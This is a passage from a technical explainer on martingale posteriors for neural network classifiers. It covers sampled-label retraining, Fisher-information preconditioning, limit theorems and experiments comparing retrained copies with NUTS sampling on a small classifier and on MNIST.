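where qₖ is the old probability of class k and pₖ the new one. Apart from a constant, this is the loss for training on the old network's soft labels. Soft labels create no spread by themselves, but here they hold the old fit in place while the sampled labels move it. Take a picture with the observed label "cat" and an old "cat" probability of 0.75. Raising that probability to 0.9 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.288 to 0.105, which rewards memorisation. The Bregman divergence would rise from 0 to 0.092.

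For eight identical pictures and one sampled label, the objective has its minimum at

(8 × 0.75 + label) / 9

This is 7/9 if the label is "cat" and 6/9 if it is "dog", exactly as in the urn.

The objective does not determine how long to train on the new labels. Wang and Holmes use held-out validation data to find the best number of training iterations for the n real examples. They then scale that number in proportion to each batch's size, so a batch of 0.1n labels gets a tenth as many iterations.

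### One gradient step per label

Cui and Walker do away with refitting. In a classifier, their method works as follows:

1. Start from the fitted parameters θ.
2. Pick an input x and draw a label y from the current class probabilities.
3. Replace θ with θ + ε ∇ log p(y | x, θ), where ε is the step size.
4. Reduce ε and return to step 2, until the run has used m labels.
5. Carry out K such runs from the same starting point, with different random draws.

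Zhumekenov and colleagues set the step size at step k to τ/(n + k), where n is the size of the dataset and τ is a constant that they tune by hand. The step size has to shrink because each step adds variance between runs in proportion to the square of the step size. With a constant step size, this variance would grow without limit. The squares of 1/(n + k) add up to roughly 1/n, so the total is finite and smaller for larger datasets. Cui and Walker illustrate this with 50 observations from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Their formula gives the final estimate of the mean a variance of 0.0198, compared with 0.0200 for the exact posterior under a flat prior.

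A single gradient step only approximates a full refit, but the errors need not accumulate. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) compares estimates from both methods along the same runs for logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single-layer network. In the two runs it plots, the gap between step-by-step updates and maximum likelihood refits stays small as the number of sampled labels grows. This is encouraging but not conclusive for deep networks, whose loss is much less regular.

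One can also multiply the gradient by a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the steps in different parameter directions. Zhumekenov and colleagues show that the average push remains zero as long as the matrix depends only on earlier steps. Adam, a widely used optimiser, violates this condition because it divides each gradient by a measure of recent gradient sizes that includes the current one. This shrinks large gradients more than small ones, and the less likely label always produces the larger gradient. In the extreme case, where only the sign of the gradient is used, the "cat" logit would go up by one unit with probability 0.75 and down by one unit with probability 0.25, so the network would grow more confident from its own sampled labels. Adam's bias is much weaker because the current gradient has little weight in its measure of recent sizes, but the bias acts at every step. Clipping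 large gradients can cause the same kind of drift.

Few researchers have applied these methods directly to neural classifiers. Zhumekenov and colleagues did so on a small artificial problem and on MNIST's handwritten digits. Wang and Holmes tested classification only with boosted decision trees and an automated system that combines trees with neural networks, and refitted both from scratch after each batch. Wu and Williamson, in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks Using Data Augmentation*, construct a martingale posterior for image classifiers, but they simulate data by altering or blending training images (data augmentation) rather than by sampling labels from the network. No one appears to have tested these methods on text classifiers.

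### Inputs, starting point and number of labels

The inputs for the sampled labels should resemble those that collecting more data would produce. Wang and Holmes list three sources: the training inputs, a generative model of the inputs, and unlabelled data, such as hospital scans that no doctor has assessed. Zhumekenov and colleagues draw from the training inputs with replacement, which requires no extra data.

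The choice of where to draw inputs may matter less than expected. On a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the training data, Wang and Holmes found that drawing inputs evenly from the whole range gave nearly the same uncertainty as drawing them from the training inputs. They attribute much of the uncertainty in such a gap to the random functions the copies start with, because labels at the training inputs barely change those functions inside the gap. The score-based procedure starts every copy from the same parameters, so it lacks this source of variation.

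All copies can also share one sequence of inputs and differ only in their labels. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) finds that this gives approximately the same posterior and is much faster. In least-squares regression, the slowest part of each update depends only on the inputs, so the copies can share it. A neural network's gradient also depends on its current parameters, so copies of a network can't share most of that computation.

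The starting point matters because a martingale's average stays where it began. If the first fit is biased, the runs will spread out around the biased value. For MNIST, Zhumekenov and colleagues started from a network they had trained for 20 passes through the data, when the validation loss began to rise. Wang and Holmes train a new starting network for every copy, so their spread includes the effect of random starting weights as well as that of the sampled labels.

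As in the counting case, the number of sampled labels should grow with the dataset. Zhumekenov and colleagues used 5,000 steps for 500 training examples and a million steps for 54,000. By the urn formula, these runs reach 91% and 95% of the limiting variance. They also mention, but did not try, stopping much earlier and adding normally distributed noise to represent the remaining steps. They think this could reduce the million steps to a few thousand if the preconditioner captures the local shape of the loss well.

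### Reading off the result for one input

Each retrained copy then gives the new input a probability for every class. Suppose four copies classify an unclear digit that could be a 3, a 5 or an 8.

| | 3 | 5 | 8 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.613 |
| Copy 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 |
| Copy 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.394 |
| Copy 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.943 |
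| Average | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.780 (of the averaged probabilities) |
| Standard deviation | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.025 | |

The mean of the four individual entropies is 0.712, so the mutual information is 0.780 − 0.712 = 0.067 nats, after rounding. All four copies give 3 the highest probability, but they differ in how high that probability is. The table also shows that the disagreement is between 3 and 5, which can't be seen from the mutual information alone.

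*A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning* (2021) reports a separate standard deviation for each class in this way, using networks trained on resampled data. Zhumekenov and colleagues average the standard deviation over all classes and test images. This average can be small even when a few classes have much larger standard deviations. For example, if a ten-digit classifier has a standard deviation of 0.1 for two digits and zero for the other eight, the average is only 0.02.

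The copies' average prediction may differ from the original network's even if the retraining worked correctly. Gradient steps on sampled labels keep the average parameters constant, but the softmax function is not linear, so the average probability can still change. For example, if the original probability is 0.9 and the logit rises by two in half of the copies and falls by two in the other half, the average logit stays the same, but the probabilities become 0.985 and 0.55, which average to 0.77.

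Four copies are too few for a reliable estimate. If the probabilities are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation has a typical error of 16% with 20 copies, 7% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. When the spread is small, mutual information estimated from K copies is about (K − 1)/K of its true value, so it is a quarter too low with four copies. A 95% interval needs more copies, since even with 100, each end depends on the two or three most extreme values. The number of copies used in practice varies widely. Wang and Holmes use between 16 and 50 in several experiments, mainly to improve predictions. *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) computes mutual information from 100 bootstrap refits in a small example, and *Moment Martingale Posteriors* uses 2,000 runs for logistic regression.

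### Computational cost

The table compares how much computation each procedure needs to produce one more copy of the MNIST network. The original network was trained for 20 passes through 54,000 images in batches of 48, or 22,500 gradient steps. Only the last row describes runs that Zhumekenov and colleagues carried out, and the other two rows are calculations.

| Procedure | Sampled labels | Passes through the data | Gradient steps in sequence |
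|---|---|---|---|
| Complete set of new labels | 54,000 | 20 | 22,500 |
| Batches of 0.1n, up to 6n labels | 324,000 | 140 | 157,500 |
| One gradient step per label | 1,000,000 | 18.5 | 1,000,000 |

The second row includes training a new starting network for each copy. The total would be 120 passes if all copies shared one. The score-based procedure processes about as many images as ordinary training, but one at a time. Modern hardware processes images much faster in batches, so a million single-image steps may take far longer than 22,500 steps on batches of 48. Zhumekenov and colleagues needed 69 minutes for 100 copies on six processor threads without a preconditioner, and up to 115 minutes with one. They leave faster versions that use batches or graphics processors to future work.

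The copies can be trained in parallel, so with enough machines, training 100 takes no longer than training one. Using them still takes a lot of computation, because every new input has to pass through all K networks.

Retraining only the last layer would reduce both requirements. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) does this with the ordinary bootstrap. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it uses a pretrained network to turn each image into 4,032 numbers, called features, and then works on the layers that follow. The same approach should work with sampled labels. One would compute the features of each image once, and each copy would be a logistic regression on those features. But the copies would all rely on the same features, so their spread would not include uncertainty about the features.

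## When the spread should equal the Bayesian posterior

When the pictures are identical, adding sampled labels one at a time gives exactly a Bayesian posterior. That proof doesn't carry over to a neural network, whose class probabilities vary with the input and whose gradient steps only approximate a refit. The argument that its spread should match the posterior anyway rests on four premises:

1. All epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about labels that nobody has seen.
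2. The network's class probabilities are close to the posterior predictive, although they come from a single fit.
3. Training on a sampled label has about the same effect as a Bayesian update, so the expected prediction does not drift.
4. Unlimited labels would determine the quantity of interest.

Even if all four conditions hold, the spread has the right width only if the training steps are the right size, and the simplest choice of step size makes the width badly wrong.

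### What unlimited labels would settle

The first premise comes from Fong and colleagues and is based on the idea that complete data would leave no uncertainty. *Contribution to the discussion of “Martingale posterior distributions”* (Draper and Guo, 2023) traces this idea to a 1922 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher.

Some models violate this condition. *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, another comment on the same paper, gives the example of a regression in which the statistician adds terms as the data grow, so there are always far more coefficients than observations. With a normal prior on the coefficients, uncertainty remains even after infinitely many observations. A network of fixed size avoids this particular problem because the labels eventually outnumber its parameters.

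For such a network, which inputs are labeled matters more. Suppose the city hospital trained its network only on adults' scans. If the runs draw their inputs from those scans, even unlimited labels provide no direct information about children's fractures. A Bayesian posterior can be wide for a child's scan, because parameter settings that give the same predictions for adults may differ in their predictions for children. The runs would have to draw children's scans as well to resolve that difference.

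Sampled labels can't show that the model itself is wrong, since the model generates them. An ordinary Bayesian posterior has the same limitation, so this gives no reason to expect the spread to differ from the posterior, though it limits how far either can be trusted.

### One fit in place of an average

A Bayesian would draw each new label from the posterior predictive, whereas a network draws it from the plug-in predictive. Cui and Walker calculate how much this matters for the mean of a normal distribution with a known variance σ². After n observations, the Bayesian draws the next one with variance σ²(1 + 1/n), where the extra σ²/n reflects uncertainty about the mean. The plug-in predictive leaves that part out. Over an unlimited run, the Bayesian draws give the mean a variance of exactly σ²/n, and the plug-in draws give

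σ² × (1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + …)

For ten observations with σ² = 1, the variance is 0.095 instead of 0.1. The difference is of order 1/n², about as large as the difference that changing the prior would make.

The approximation is much worse when the fit is overconfident. If the training pictures are eight cats and no dogs, every sampled label is "cat" and the spread is zero, whereas a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next picture a 0.9 probability of being a cat, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.090. In a milder case, a network gives a probability of 0.999 where the posterior predictive is 0.95, and its sampled labels have only about a fiftieth of the variance of labels drawn from the posterior predictive.

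The spread can be close to the posterior even when a model has many parameters. Wang and Holmes analyse a linear model with normal noise. They sample from a single regularised estimate and prove that the result stays close to the exact posterior, relative to the posterior's width, however many parameters the model has, even infinitely many. In that model, though, the estimate equals the posterior mean, and nobody knows whether a trained network's parameters are near the mean of any sensible posterior.

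### A gradient step as a Bayesian update

Cui and Walker also explain why a gradient step resembles a Bayesian update. If a posterior is narrow and has mean θ, then one more label y moves the mean to approximately

θ + (posterior variance) × ∇ log p(y | θ)

The gradient measures how much better the label fits if θ changes slightly, and a wider posterior allows a larger change. The formula is exact for the six cats and two dogs. If θ is the probability of "cat", the posterior variance is 0.75 × 0.25 / 9 = 0.0208, and the gradient for a "cat" label is 1/0.75 = 1.333. Adding their product, 0.0278, raises the share of cats from 0.75 to 0.778, or 7/9.

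The derivation assumes that the posterior has a single narrow peak. A network's posterior may have many separate peaks, and its mean may lie between them, at parameter values that fit the data poorly. Small gradient steps from a fitted network usually stay around the peak where they started, so at best they reproduce the part of the posterior around that peak.

The lack of drift also doesn't guarantee the correct spread. The average gradient is zero for any step size, so runs with steps ten times too large still form a martingale, but their parameters spread about ten times too far. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (Xu, Chen and Jiang, 2026) therefore treats the martingale property and the correct variance as separate questions.

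### Weights and prediction functions

Doob's theorem about Bayesian posteriors requires the model to be identifiable, meaning that different parameter settings always give different distributions of data. Neural networks are not identifiable. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b to get the logit. The weights 2 and 3 give the same predictions as 1 and 6, so even with unlimited labels we can determine only the product of the weights. Reordering the units in a layer also changes the weights without changing any prediction, and a layer of 84 units has about 10¹²⁶ orderings.

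Wang and Holmes suggest treating all parameter settings with the same prediction function as one. Each run then only has to converge to a function from inputs to class probabilities. One should therefore measure the spread in the class probabilities, which are the same for equivalent settings.

But labels identify the function only at inputs like those the runs use. Suppose one corner pixel is zero in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight attached to that pixel is then always zero, so gradient steps never change the weight and all copies keep the same value. A Bayesian posterior would leave the weight as uncertain as it was under the prior. If a new image has a mark in that corner, this weight adds variation to the posterior's predictions but not to the copies' predictions.

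### The size of the spread

The spread the copies should have depends on the Fisher information I, the variance of the gradient of the log-likelihood for one label. For a single logit, this gradient is the label minus the class probability p, so I = p(1 − p).

Suppose that the runs take plain gradient steps of size 1/(n + k). Step k adds about I/(n + k)² to the variance between runs. The sum of 1/(n + k)² over all steps is roughly 1/n, so the total is

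variance from plain steps ≈ I / n

For a large dataset, the posterior variance is instead

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nI)

More information about a parameter should make its distribution narrower, but plain steps make it wider. They give the correct variance only if the information, I, is 1. For a single logit, I is at most 0.25, so the spread is always too small.

| Class probability | Fisher information | n × variance from plain steps | n × posterior variance | Plain variance too small by a factor of |
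|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 5.33 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 123 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 101 | 10,200 |

For 600 cats and 200 dogs, the standard deviation of the class probability should be 0.015, but plain gradient steps give 0.003. At a class probability of 0.99, they give a standard deviation about 100 times too small.

A weight that multiplies an input value x has information x²p(1 − p), which can be much more than a logit has. With p = 0.75 and x = 10, this is 18.75, and plain steps make the variance 352 times too large. With the same p and x = 1, they make it 28 times too small. Recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres would therefore multiply the logit's variance by 10,000, although the data would be the same.

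A network has parameter directions of both kinds, so no single step size works for all of them. Zhumekenov and colleagues trained a small network with plain steps, and its weights varied far too little while its logits varied far too much.

### Correcting the scale

The remedy is to multiply each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information:

θ + I⁻¹ ∇ log p(y | θ) / (n + k)

The variance is then I⁻¹ × I × I⁻¹ / n = I⁻¹/n, as in the posterior. For a single logit, the step becomes (label − p) / ((n + k) p(1 − p)). A small change in the logit changes the class probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the class probability moves by about (label − p)/(n + k), as in the urn's update.

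When a network has many parameters, I is a matrix with one row and one column for each. For the MNIST network of Zhumekenov and colleagues, which has 47,154 parameters, I would take up about 9 gigabytes, and inverting it would take far more computation than ordinary training steps.

Keeping only the diagonal of the information matrix takes less compute but ignores how parameters interact. Suppose 100 weights act on almost identical inputs, and each has an information of 1. Dividing by the diagonal changes nothing, because every entry is 1. But the weights all move in the same direction at each step, so the variance of their sum is 100²/n, or 10,000/n. The correct value is 1/n, because the labels constrain the sum as strongly as they would constrain a single weight.

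Xu and colleagues instead take plain steps and multiply the total change in the parameters by I⁻¹ at the end of each run. This gives the same variance for large datasets and needs the inverse only once. They estimate I from the gradients computed during the runs. A single short run gives an unreliable estimate, so they recommend pooling many runs. They applied the method to the directions of ocean currents, using a model with only two parameters, so I was easy to invert.

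### Two limit theorems

Fong and Yiu (2026), in *Asymptotics for a class of parametric martingale posteriors*, prove two theorems about runs with inverse-Fisher steps. The predictive central limit theorem keeps the real data fixed and describes what happens as the number of sampled labels grows. Let θ_N be the parameter once there are N labels in total, real and sampled, and let θ∞ be the value where the run finally settles. For large N,

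θ∞ − θ_N is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance I(θ_N)⁻¹ / N

This justifies replacing the remaining steps of a run with normally distributed noise. Fong and Yiu tried this with ten observations from an exponential distribution. Twenty simulated observations plus noise gave almost the same distribution as nearly 20,000 simulated observations. Twenty without noise gave a distribution that was too narrow. Noise alone also gave a poor match, because the early steps create a skew that a normal distribution lacks.

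The theorem requires the gradient to have mean zero and finite variance, and the Fisher information to be positive and to change continuously with θ. Extreme steps must also be rare. Fong and Yiu give a sufficient condition for this: the average fourth power of the rescaled gradient, I⁻¹ ∇ log p(y | θ), is at most B + Cθ⁴ for some constants B and C.

When the parameter is the class probability, the rescaled gradient is the label minus p, which never exceeds 1 in size, so the condition holds. When the parameter is the logit, the condition fails, because the fourth power of the rescaled gradient grows exponentially as the logit moves away from zero. For example, if "cat" has a probability of 0.01, a sampled "cat" label gives a rescaled gradient of 100. With 100 labels, that one label raises the logit by about 1. At a probability of 0.001, it would raise the logit by about 10. The theorem may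 still hold, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, jumps this large can make a run unstable in practice.

The second theorem concerns a growing set of real data. The classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that an ordinary posterior eventually becomes normal, with a variance of 1/(nI), whatever reasonable prior one starts from. Fong and Yiu prove a counterpart for the martingale posterior:

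√n (θ∞ − θ̂) → normal with mean 0 and variance I(θ*)⁻¹

Here θ̂ is the initial fit and θ* the true parameter. Besides the conditions above, including the one on fourth powers, the result requires that the inverse information vary smoothly near θ* and that θ̂ converge to θ* with probability one. The result extends to models with several parameters and to regression with inputs drawn from the training set, where I is the average information over those inputs.

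An ordinary posterior is centred near the maximum likelihood estimate, whereas the martingale posterior stays centred on the initial fit. The martingale posterior therefore has correct coverage only if that fit is about as accurate as the maximum likelihood estimate.

### If the model is wrong

Correct coverage also depends on the model being correctly specified, meaning some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution of the data. The preprint *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* (Fong and Yiu, 2024) shows that the limit theorem holds without this assumption, as long as the initial fit converges. But the variance in the theorem comes from the model alone, so it may no longer match the actual error of the fit.

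Suppose someone accidentally entered each of 400 pictures into a dataset twice, and the model treats the 800 labels as independent. If three quarters of the pictures are cats, the model's standard deviation for the share of cats is 0.015, but the correct value for 400 pictures is 0.022. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true share only about 83% of the time.

*Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) splits the total error into three parts: the noise from simulating only finitely many observations, the variation due to limited real data, and the fixed gap between the truth and the value the model would reach with unlimited real data. Sampled labels cannot reveal that gap, but it can be zero even for a wrong model if the model's errors don't affect the quantity of interest.

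In a regression example with a misspecified model, Wang and colleagues found that 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 78.5% of the time. They widen the intervals by starting each run from a different bootstrap resample of the real data. Fong and Yiu suggest rescaling the steps so that the spread matches the actual variance of the initial fit, but neither method removes a fixed bias.

### Algorithms that are nearly optimal on average

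Wang and Holmes also give a second justification for the method, which can apply even when there are more parameters than examples. They suppose that the task is drawn at random from a large family of tasks, such as similar image classification problems. Someone who knew the family could use it as a prior and calculate the exact posterior for the task. In practice nobody knows the family, but experience may show that a certain training algorithm does well across such tasks.

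Their theorem states that if the algorithm's average error is close enough to the best possible, and some further conditions hold, its martingale posterior is close to the Bayesian posterior with the family as the prior. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one has to move probability, in root-mean-square terms, to turn one distribution into the other. On average over tasks,

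E[(distance between the two posteriors)²] / E[posterior variance] → 0

as n grows. In other words, the discrepancy becomes negligible compared with the uncertainty itself.

The posterior mean has the smallest possible average squared error, and any other estimate exceeds that minimum by its average squared distance from the posterior mean. An algorithm with almost no excess error at any dataset size must therefore stay close to the posterior mean as labels arrive. As the number of labels grows without limit, the posterior mean converges to a random draw from the posterior.

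The excess can shrink quickly, as the counting case shows. Suppose each task is a kind of picture whose true share of cats is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After n pictures, the best estimate of that share adds one to each count before dividing, and has an average squared error of 1/(6(n + 2)). The raw share has an error of 1/(6n), which is larger by a fraction 2/n, or 25% for eight pictures and 0.02% for the hospital's 10,000 scans.

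The theorem also requires the updates to form at least an approximate martingale. A small change in the parameters or in the sampled observation must cause only a small change in the update, and similar parameters must give similar distributions of data. The average update must depend almost linearly on the difference between the current parameters and those that generated the data. Wang and Holmes verify the conditions for some standard distributions, including that of a binary label, and for the linear model, which may have infinitely many parameters.

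An algorithm's good record on similar datasets is only indirect evidence for the main assumption. The record shows that the algorithm beats its competitors, but the theorem depends on how it compares with the best possible algorithm, whose error is unknown for realistic images.

### An exact result for discriminant classifiers

We can write down the martingale posterior for discriminant classifiers without running any simulation. These classifiers model the features of each class with a normal distribution and use Bayes' rule to compute class probabilities. In linear discriminant analysis, all classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, while in quadratic discriminant analysis each class has its own.

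Bissiri and Borrotti (2026), in *Martingale posteriors for generative classifiers*, sample features as well as labels. They draw a class with probability equal to its current share, draw features from that class's normal distribution, and update the share and the mean. They prove that the predictions stay free of drift only if the covariance of the chosen class also shrinks at each update, by a factor of

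1 − 1/(M + 1)²

where M is the number of examples in the class so far. The variance within a run of the urn shrinks by the same factor, for the same reason.

In the limit, the class shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with the observed counts as parameters. The Dirichlet extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes. For a class with M real examples and an estimated covariance Σ, the limiting mean follows a normal distribution around the observed mean, with covariance Σ/(M + 1), and the class covariance converges to MΣ/(M + 1). One can draw shares and means directly from these distributions and calculate the class probabilities for any input.

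On a dataset of 846 vehicle silhouettes, with 18 features and four types of vehicle, averaging over such draws raised the accuracy of quadratic discriminant analysis from 81.8% to 84.2% and reduced its log loss from 1.280 to 0.564. For linear discriminant analysis, accuracy stayed at 75.6% and the log loss fell only from 0.525 to 0.519. These scores measure the averaged predictions, so they don't show whether the spread has the right width.

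The spread may be too narrow because the covariance ends at the same value in every run. The spread therefore includes no uncertainty about the covariance, whereas an ordinary Bayesian analysis normally would. In the quadratic version, the classifier has to estimate 171 separate covariance entries for each class from about 200 vehicles. The method is exactly a martingale posterior, but not the posterior of the usual Bayesian model.

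### Assumptions that deep networks may not meet

Wang and Holmes state that their theorem does not cover deep networks. The theorem applies to algorithms that process examples one at a time and use each only once, and its near-optimality condition is about that kind of training. The MNIST network went through its training data 20 times, and good performance after 20 passes does not show that one pass is nearly optimal. No one has shown that a deep network's updates meet the theorem's smoothness and linearity conditions either.

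The theorems of Fong and Yiu require an invertible Fisher information matrix, which a network with a permanently blank pixel or interchangeable weights does not have. A common workaround is to add a small constant λ to the diagonal before inverting. In a direction with information I, the variance then becomes

I / (n(I + λ)²)

If I is much larger than λ, this variance is close to the correct 1/(nI). If I equals λ, the variance is a quarter of the correct value, and if I is zero, the variance is zero. The spread is therefore too small in directions about which the data contain almost no information, and the choice of λ determines which directions these are.

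Fong and Yiu also keep the number of parameters fixed while the dataset grows without limit. The MNIST network is far from this limit, with almost as many parameters as training images. Its initial fit is not a maximum likelihood estimate either, because Zhumekenov and colleagues penalised large weights and stopped training early. Both choices change the point around which the copies spread.

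## Tests against Bayesian sampling and other baselines

The existing theorems don't cover deep networks, so only experiments can show whether the spread of retrained networks matches a Bayesian posterior. Zhumekenov and colleagues seem to have run the only such experiment on a neural classifier, using a network with just 20 parameters. The mutual information ranged from a ninth of the Bayesian reference value to 33 times it, depending on the preconditioner. In other experiments, averaging retrained models improved predictions, but this is weaker evidence about the spread.

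### How a sampler draws from the posterior

Bayes' rule gives the posterior density at any parameter setting, up to an unknown constant factor. This is enough to run Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through parameter space that in the long run spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The points along the walk, called a chain, serve as copies of the network.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to move further between samples. It treats the parameters θ as the position of a ball in a landscape of height −log p(θ | D), so that probable settings lie in valleys. Each new sample takes four steps:

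1. Give the ball a random push r, drawn from a normal distribution.
2. Follow its motion in many small steps, calculating the slope at each one.
3. Compare the total energy, −log p(θ | D) + |r|²/2, at the start and the end of the path.
4. Move to the end point if the energy has not risen. If it has risen by Δ, move there with probability exp(−Δ) and otherwise stay.

A ball moving without friction would keep the same energy, so the last step only corrects for the errors of the small steps. The method takes a lot of computation because every slope calculation uses the whole training set, and one sample can require thousands of these calculations.

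The path must also be long enough to end far from its start, but not so long that it turns around and comes back. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) extends each path until it begins to double back. It also tunes the step size during a warm-up period, whose samples the user discards.

### A classifier with 20 parameters

Zhumekenov and colleagues drew 500 training points at random from a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. At a distance r from the centre, the true probability of class 1 is

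p = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(0.5 − r²)))

The two classes are equally likely on a circle of radius 0.71, and the label is nearly certain well inside or outside it. The network has two hidden layers, the first with three units and the second with two.

The reference was a set of 1,000 samples from a single NUTS chain, kept after a warm-up of the same length, with a standard normal prior on every parameter. All the retraining runs started from the average of the parameters over these samples. This makes the test easier, because the copies spread around the centre of the distribution they are supposed to match. Someone without a sampler would have to start from an ordinary trained network.

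The runs differed in their preconditioner. Besides the diagonal version, Zhumekenov and colleagues tried a block version, which keeps the interactions within each layer's weights or biases, and a full version, which keeps them all. They calculated each version once at the start, kept it as a running average over the steps, or recalculated it every 500 steps. They measured the results on 5,000 new points.

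| Method | Log loss | Calibration error | Mutual information | Standard deviation | Variance of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS | 0.167 | 0.021 | 0.0115 | 0.0388 | 0.95 |
| Average of the NUTS parameters | 0.166 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 | none |
| No preconditioner | 0.232 | 0.092 | 0.1709 | 0.1991 | 9.46 |
| Diagonal, fixed | 0.169 | 0.022 | 0.0131 | 0.0392 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal, running average | 0.172 | 0.025 | 0.0203 | 0.0501 | 0.85 |
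| Diagonal, every 500 steps | 0.170 | 0.023 | 0.0142 | 0.0413 | 0.55 |
| Block, fixed | 0.177 | 0.034 | 0.0371 | 0.0846 | 0.93 |
| Block, running average | 0.187 | 0.045 | 0.0458 | 0.0973 | 1.70 |
| Block, every 500 steps | 0.172 | 0.027 | 0.0239 | 0.0677 | 8.99 |
| Full, fixed | 0.339 | 0.170 | 0.3847 | 0.3595 | 128.86 |
| Full, running average | 0.166 | 0.018 | 0.0013 | 0.0117 | 0.13 |
| Full, every 500 steps | 0.243 | 0.093 | 0.2230 | 0.2555 | 37.95 |

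Accuracy hardly varied, staying between 91.9% and 93.0% for every method.

The fixed diagonal version is much closer to NUTS, the reference, than the block version with a running average, which Zhumekenov and colleagues recommend. Its mutual information is 14% higher than that of NUTS and its standard deviation 1% higher, whereas the recommended version has four times the mutual information of NUTS and 2.5 times the standard deviation. Zhumekenov and colleagues say that the fixed diagonal version collapses to an almost deterministic posterior because its mutual information is below 0.015, but NUTS gives 0.0115, so by that standard it has collapsed too. The weights do barely move in the diagonal version, with about a thousandth of their variance under NUTS, but the methods should be compared on their class probabilities.

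The close match may be due in large part to tuning. Zhumekenov and colleagues used steps 0.3 times the standard size in the diagonal runs to keep them numerically stable. When the spread is small, mutual information grows with the square of the step size, so standard steps would have given roughly eleven times as much. The full matrix, which the limit theorems require, performed worst of all when it was fixed at the start, even with steps a tenth of the standard size.

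Averages over the square can match even when the uncertainty is in the wrong places. The fixed block version reproduces the average variance of the logit to within 3%, yet its mutual information is three times too high. A change in the logit affects the class probabilities most where the two classes are about equally likely, and hardly at all where one class is nearly certain. Maps of the square show that the copies disagree most near the circle under NUTS, as expected, but in the recommended version they disagree less on the circle than elsewhere. Zhumekenov and colleagues suggest that the copies agree on the boundary but vary deep inside each class. They published no such map for the fixed diagonal version, so it is unclear whether its uncertainty is in the right places.

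### How good the reference is

The true class probabilities are known in this test, so the reference method, NUTS, can itself be checked. A classifier that predicted these probabilities exactly would have an average log loss of 0.129. NUTS scored 0.167, a shortfall of 0.038. Its mutual information, which serves as its estimate of that shortfall, is only 0.0115, less than a third of the actual figure. The estimate is closer for the recommended block version, with mutual information of 0.046 against a shortfall of 0.058, but this is partly because the extra spread made the predictions worse.

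The prior may explain some of the error. The true logit falls from 10 at the centre to −10 at a distance of 1. A network needs large weights to change its logit that quickly, and a standard normal prior makes large weights improbable. The NUTS networks are indeed less confident than they should be, with an average entropy of 0.203 compared with 0.129 for the true probabilities. A network with five hidden units may also be unable to fit a circular boundary accurately. In either case, the posterior would be too narrow to include the true probabilities, and a method that matched it perfectly would have the same error.

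The runs have no explicit prior, as Zhumekenov and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the differences from NUTS could come from the prior instead of the retraining. They also report results for only one training set, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary with another 500 points.

Retraining took less time than sampling, but only because it used more processor threads. NUTS took 405 seconds on one thread. The retraining runs took between 107 and 287 seconds on six threads. The recommended version took 163 seconds, which amounts to up to 980 seconds of total processor time, more than twice as much as NUTS. More processors would speed up retraining further, whereas the steps of a single NUTS chain have to run in order. However, six NUTS chains could also run at once, and in this experiment the retraining could not start without the NUTS result.

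### Handwritten digits

Zhumekenov and colleagues considered NUTS too computationally demanding for the MNIST network, which has 47,154 parameters, so they ran no Bayesian reference. They compared the original network with 100 copies, each retrained for a million steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error | Mutual information | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98.77% | 0.038 | 0.0012 | 0 | 0 |
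| No preconditioner | 98.77% | 0.038 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Diagonal, fixed | 98.37% | 0.991 | 0.6050 | 1.8770 | 0.2631 |
| Diagonal, running average | 97.97% | 0.458 | 0.3266 | 0.9079 | 0.1488 |
| Diagonal, every 500 steps | 98.63% | 0.094 | 0.0581 | 0.1737 | 0.0410 |

Without a preconditioner, the copies are practically identical to the original network. Zhumekenov and colleagues call this version safe but say it provides no epistemic uncertainty. Its good calibration comes from the original, so the 69 minutes of retraining added almost nothing.

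With the fixed diagonal preconditioner, the mutual information is 1.877 nats, close to the maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. The average entropy of a single copy is only 0.061 nats, so each copy typically puts nearly all its probability on one digit, but the digit differs between copies. The accuracy and calibration error imply that the averaged prediction gives its most likely digit a probability of only about 0.38. That digit is still correct 98% of the time, because the wrong answers are scattered over the other nine, so accuracy alone hardly reveals the problem.

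The correct mutual information for this network is unknown. The four versions' estimates differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand, so at most one or two can be close to it. The diagonal version, which did best in the small test, is far too wide here, since even the mildest variant more than doubled the log loss. Success on a small problem therefore doesn't show that a preconditioner or step size will work on a larger one. Zhumekenov and colleagues had already reduced the diagonal steps to between 0.05 and 0.08 of the standard size after a rough manual search.

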